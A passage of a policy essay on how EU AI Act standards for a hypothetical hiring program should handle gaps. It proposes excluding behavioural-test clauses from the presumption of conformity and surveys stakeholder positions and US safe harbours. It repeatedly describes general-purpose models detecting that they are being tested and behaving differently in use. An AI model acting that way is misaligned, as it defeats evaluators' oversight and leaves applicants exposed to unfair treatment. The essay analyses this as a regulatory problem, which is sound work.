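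An expiry date is simpler than the version rule. The presumption for clause 7 could end after 12 months even if the model had not changed, because evaluators may have learned more about its weaknesses. The five years allowed between reviews of toy certificates would be far too long. But a date alone would let the provider replace the model the day after its assessment and keep the presumption, so it works best alongside the version rule.

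A provider that follows EN 18286 should already have procedures that can include these checks. The quality management standard covers procedures for managing system modifications, as adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The provider could use the same procedures to suspend a declaration when a supplier changes the model. This would not improve the tests, but it would make the change less likely to go unnoticed.

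### Outside checks, disclosure and refusal

The Commission could also require a notified body to check what the standard leaves out, as the AI Act already does when a standard for biometric systems is restricted. The hiring company would pay for the check and provide access to its program. The notified body would design its own fairness test, which the company had not seen and which had not been used to train the model, and the authority could ask for the test results.

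A fresh test by an outsider is useful, and the outsider has less reason to overlook a bad result, but the model may recognise that test too. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, questions whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI-specific risks. It notes that the procedure for notified bodies largely mirrors a module from the EU's 2008 framework for product law. That framework was written for products that do not react to being inspected, so an outside check would need the new comparison tests as well as a new assessor.

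The hiring company may also rent its model from a developer and have no right to inspect the model's inner workings. A notified body that has a contract only with the hiring company could then end up examining the same outputs the company did. If the notified body cannot get better evidence, it should refuse to certify the missing part rather than certify the quality of the paperwork.

Publishing the residual risk would require less access. The provider could disclose how it tested fairness, how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and which uses the results do not cover. An assessor would check this statement against the file, and the authority could compare providers' statements. Gornet and Maxwell favour standardised scores that let users compare products, and cite a related proposal by other scholars for "ethical disclosure by default".

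However, job applicants do not choose the program that ranks them. A warning may help an employer but does little for a rejected applicant, just as a map of an excavator's blind spots does not remove them. Companies that investigate test awareness thoroughly could also look worse than those that publish a vague statement. Disclosure should therefore count alongside other evidence but should not restore a presumption by itself.

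Finally, the Commission could refuse to list the standard. Providers could still follow it as good practice, but they would have to show compliance with every requirement themselves. Hiring companies would still assess themselves, but authorities could reject a poor test without rebutting a presumption. This would be excessive for the imagined standard, because it would remove the presumption from good clauses on data and access. Refusal would make more sense for a standard made up entirely of behavioural tests.

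For the hiring program, the best choice is to exclude the affected clauses and restore their presumption only for a named model version that passes an adequate comparison test. Until someone can write such a test, the clauses should be excluded without exception.

### A draft restriction

No authority has published a restriction for test awareness. The following is an illustration for the imagined standard:

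> **Restriction.** For AI systems that include a general-purpose AI model, clause 7, on behavioural tests, does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 9(6) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which requires testing to ensure that an AI system performs consistently for its intended purpose. For these systems, clause 8 does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 9(5), which requires residual risks to be acceptable, where it relies on results from clause 7. A general-purpose AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in use.

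The draft identifies the clauses, legal requirements and systems, and describes the hazard in words. If somebody cited the wrong article number, as happened with excavators, a reader would therefore have a good chance of noticing.

The restriction's boundary is still rough. It would cover a hiring program that uses a general-purpose model only to convert dates into a common format, where test awareness hardly matters. A narrow model trained only on job applications would escape it, even though that model could learn to recognise invented applications. The rough boundary is still preferable because providers and authorities can apply it. If the Commission instead referred to any model that "can distinguish test conditions from use", providers would argue that theirs cannot, and nobody has a reliable test to settle the point.

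Applying the reference to clause 8 also requires some investigation. If a provider bases its decision on clause 7 results and six months of monitoring real applicants, the authority would have to decide whether the monitoring was sufficient by itself. The provider could make this easier by recording the decision it would have made without the clause 7 results.

The draft also omits unforeseen capabilities. A sentence saying that clause 4 gives no presumption for "unknown hazards" would be accurate but would not help a provider decide what to look for. The standard's Annex Z should state that clause 4 covers only the search process. A restriction can then deal with specific capabilities as evaluators discover them.

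The Commission should set a review date for the restriction, perhaps 12 months after publication, but the restriction should not expire automatically. If it did, a faulty test would regain its legal effect whenever an official missed the deadline. The Commission also needs to review the restriction whenever CEN publishes a new edition of the standard, since the restriction would not normally carry over.

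### What the interested groups want

Most published positions concern AI standards or European standardisation generally, so what they imply for a partial presumption is partly guesswork.

Industry groups mainly want standards sooner. *Less paper more standards* (2025), from the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE, complains that sound standards wait months or years for listing because of procedural bottlenecks and "legal over-interpretation". A restriction can let the Commission list a standard it would otherwise hold back, though the association might see restrictions as another bottleneck. The association also opposes wider use of common specifications, and limiting their use would leave the Commission fewer ways to supply the missing part of a standard.

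Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, also wants a quicker process but says speed must not reduce quality. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) suggests that reviews before publication should focus more on how standards express the essential requirements than on technical content. That would be a mistake for the imagined standard, because a reviewer would find the testing clause the law requires and might never ask whether the model can detect when it is being tested.

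The review described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is more substantive, since officials check whether an AI standard accurately reflects the law. But that check would not reveal that a test is invalid, because finding that out requires trying the test on current models.

Consumer groups are more concerned about who makes the decisions. *The revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, by ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, argues that standards must not settle questions of fundamental rights. ANEC also wants the Commission to verify standards because the presumption has significant legal effects. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by ANEC and the European consumer organisation BEUC, opposes delegating lawmaking to standards bodies. Both positions suggest that the groups would support limiting clause 8, where a private standard could otherwise set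 how much unfairness is acceptable. These positions do not mean that the groups oppose AI standards, since ANEC's experts helped develop EN 18286.

Gornet and Maxwell come closest to proposing a partial presumption. They accept that a standard can define ways to measure fairness, but argue that it should not choose the measure for a given use or how much unfairness to tolerate. On their view, clause 7 could describe the test and clause 8 how to make a decision, but neither could determine whether the program was fair enough. Test awareness makes the problem worse, because it puts the measurement in doubt as well as the threshold.

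The standards specialists Bisconti and Galisai (2026) also recognise the difficulty in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, pointing to AI's random variation, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. More runs can reduce the uncertainty from random variation, and better samples can help with data, but neither would correct a test that the model can distinguish from ordinary use.

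According to adamleonsmith, the AI standards may not permit arbitrary choices by the provider, such as picking from a list of controls. This rule would prevent clause 7 from masking the gap by simply telling providers to choose a suitable test. A restriction that requires justified evidence for a specific missing part is different because the provider can choose a method but must show that it works.

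Leading AI developers do not appear to have taken a public position on partial presumptions. Anthropic's warning about test awareness supports the case for a restriction, but it does not show that the company would accept one in law.

### False assurance, uncertainty and cost

The objection about false assurance is serious, because organisations already describe AI standards too broadly. In July 2026, three months before EN 18286 was listed, BSI described it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", although it reportedly covers only two passages of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) tells consumers that the standard means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". A company that advertises a standard in such broad terms may not mention its restrictions.

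Gornet and Maxwell add that people often misread the CE mark as a guarantee of quality, and cite seriously defective breast implants and glucose monitors that carried it. A restriction will not correct this misunderstanding, but a full presumption would be more misleading, and products could still carry the CE mark if the standard were not listed. Providers should have to state the restriction in the declaration of conformity and in the instructions they give employers.

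Companies can fairly object that an exclusion leaves them uncertain about what evidence an authority will accept. They would face more uncertainty if the Commission listed nothing, because they would have to make their own case on data, records and access too. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of good comparison tests, even before it is ready to make one a binding condition.

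Waiting for complete standards would be a poor alternative. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, a German industry position, asks the Commission to postpone or ease rules until 36 months after standards are available. If the missing AI standards arrived in December 2027, that would delay the rules for hiring programs until December 2030. ANEC (2025) opposed using late standards as a reason to postpone the AI Act, arguing that the law addresses urgent risks to safety and fundamental rights. A partial listing would give companies some of the certainty they want without another delay.

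Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that businesses without harmonised standards often face costly third-party assessments. A hiring company with ten employees may also lack the staff to design a good test. According to adamleonsmith, the drafters of EN 18286 paid some attention to requirements that would not suit small firms, but did not vary the requirements by company size.

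The model's developer could run the general test-awareness checks once and give the results to all its customers. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. The hiring company would still have to test its own use, because a developer's results on programming tasks are weak evidence of how the model treats job applicants. Public authorities could maintain test data for small firms to use, and keep it unpublished so that developers can't train on it.

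The hardest objection is that nobody may be able to supply the missing evidence. An excavator maker could fit a camera, but a hiring company cannot stop a model from recognising tests, so demanding conclusive evidence could amount to a ban.

The provider can still reduce its reliance on the model. It could remove names before scoring, have people review a random sample of rejected applicants, and prevent the program from rejecting anyone automatically. An assessor can check these controls even if the model's test results are unreliable. But wording can still reveal a person's background, and human reviewers can be biased too. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the provider should not sell the program for that purpose, because the law requires the same level of protection even where the science has gaps.

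### American safe harbours

Some American laws reward companies for following an AI framework, but through liability rules instead of approval before sale. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI and gives companies a rebuttable presumption that they used reasonable care.

Texas also gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through specified means, including testing. An internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with the latest version of the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, or with another recognised framework. The law does not require an official to check whether the framework covers the hazard that led to the violation.

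Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as originally passed, was stricter. To use its defence, a company had to discover and cure the violation and comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another qualifying framework. Separately, the act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met its statutory duties. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate changes, so the original wording is more useful as a drafting example than as a guide to current Colorado law.

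Whether a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is suitable depends heavily on the law it is meant to serve. As adamleonsmith reports, the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that this standard did not fully align with the AI Act. Colorado could still judge it suitable for a different law, but Colorado's defence did not separate the standard's stronger parts from its weaker ones.

Neither state's defence has a mechanism like a European restriction. Texas automatically follows the latest version of the NIST profile, which keeps the reference current but also brings in any new gap without a separate check. Colorado's duty to cure a violation is more useful because, before relying on the defence, a hiring company would have to correct unfair treatment that its framework had missed.

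The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closer to dealing with changing models. It would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals, such as doctors, use their AI products. Developers would have to publish information about the model and update that information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the model can fail.

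This would handle known gaps better than the Texas defence does, because a developer could lose protection by not disclosing one. But the bill relies on disclosure and does not require the developer to fix the fault. The 30 days for a newly found failure also start only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that seldom looks for problems could keep its protection longer than one that tests thoroughly.
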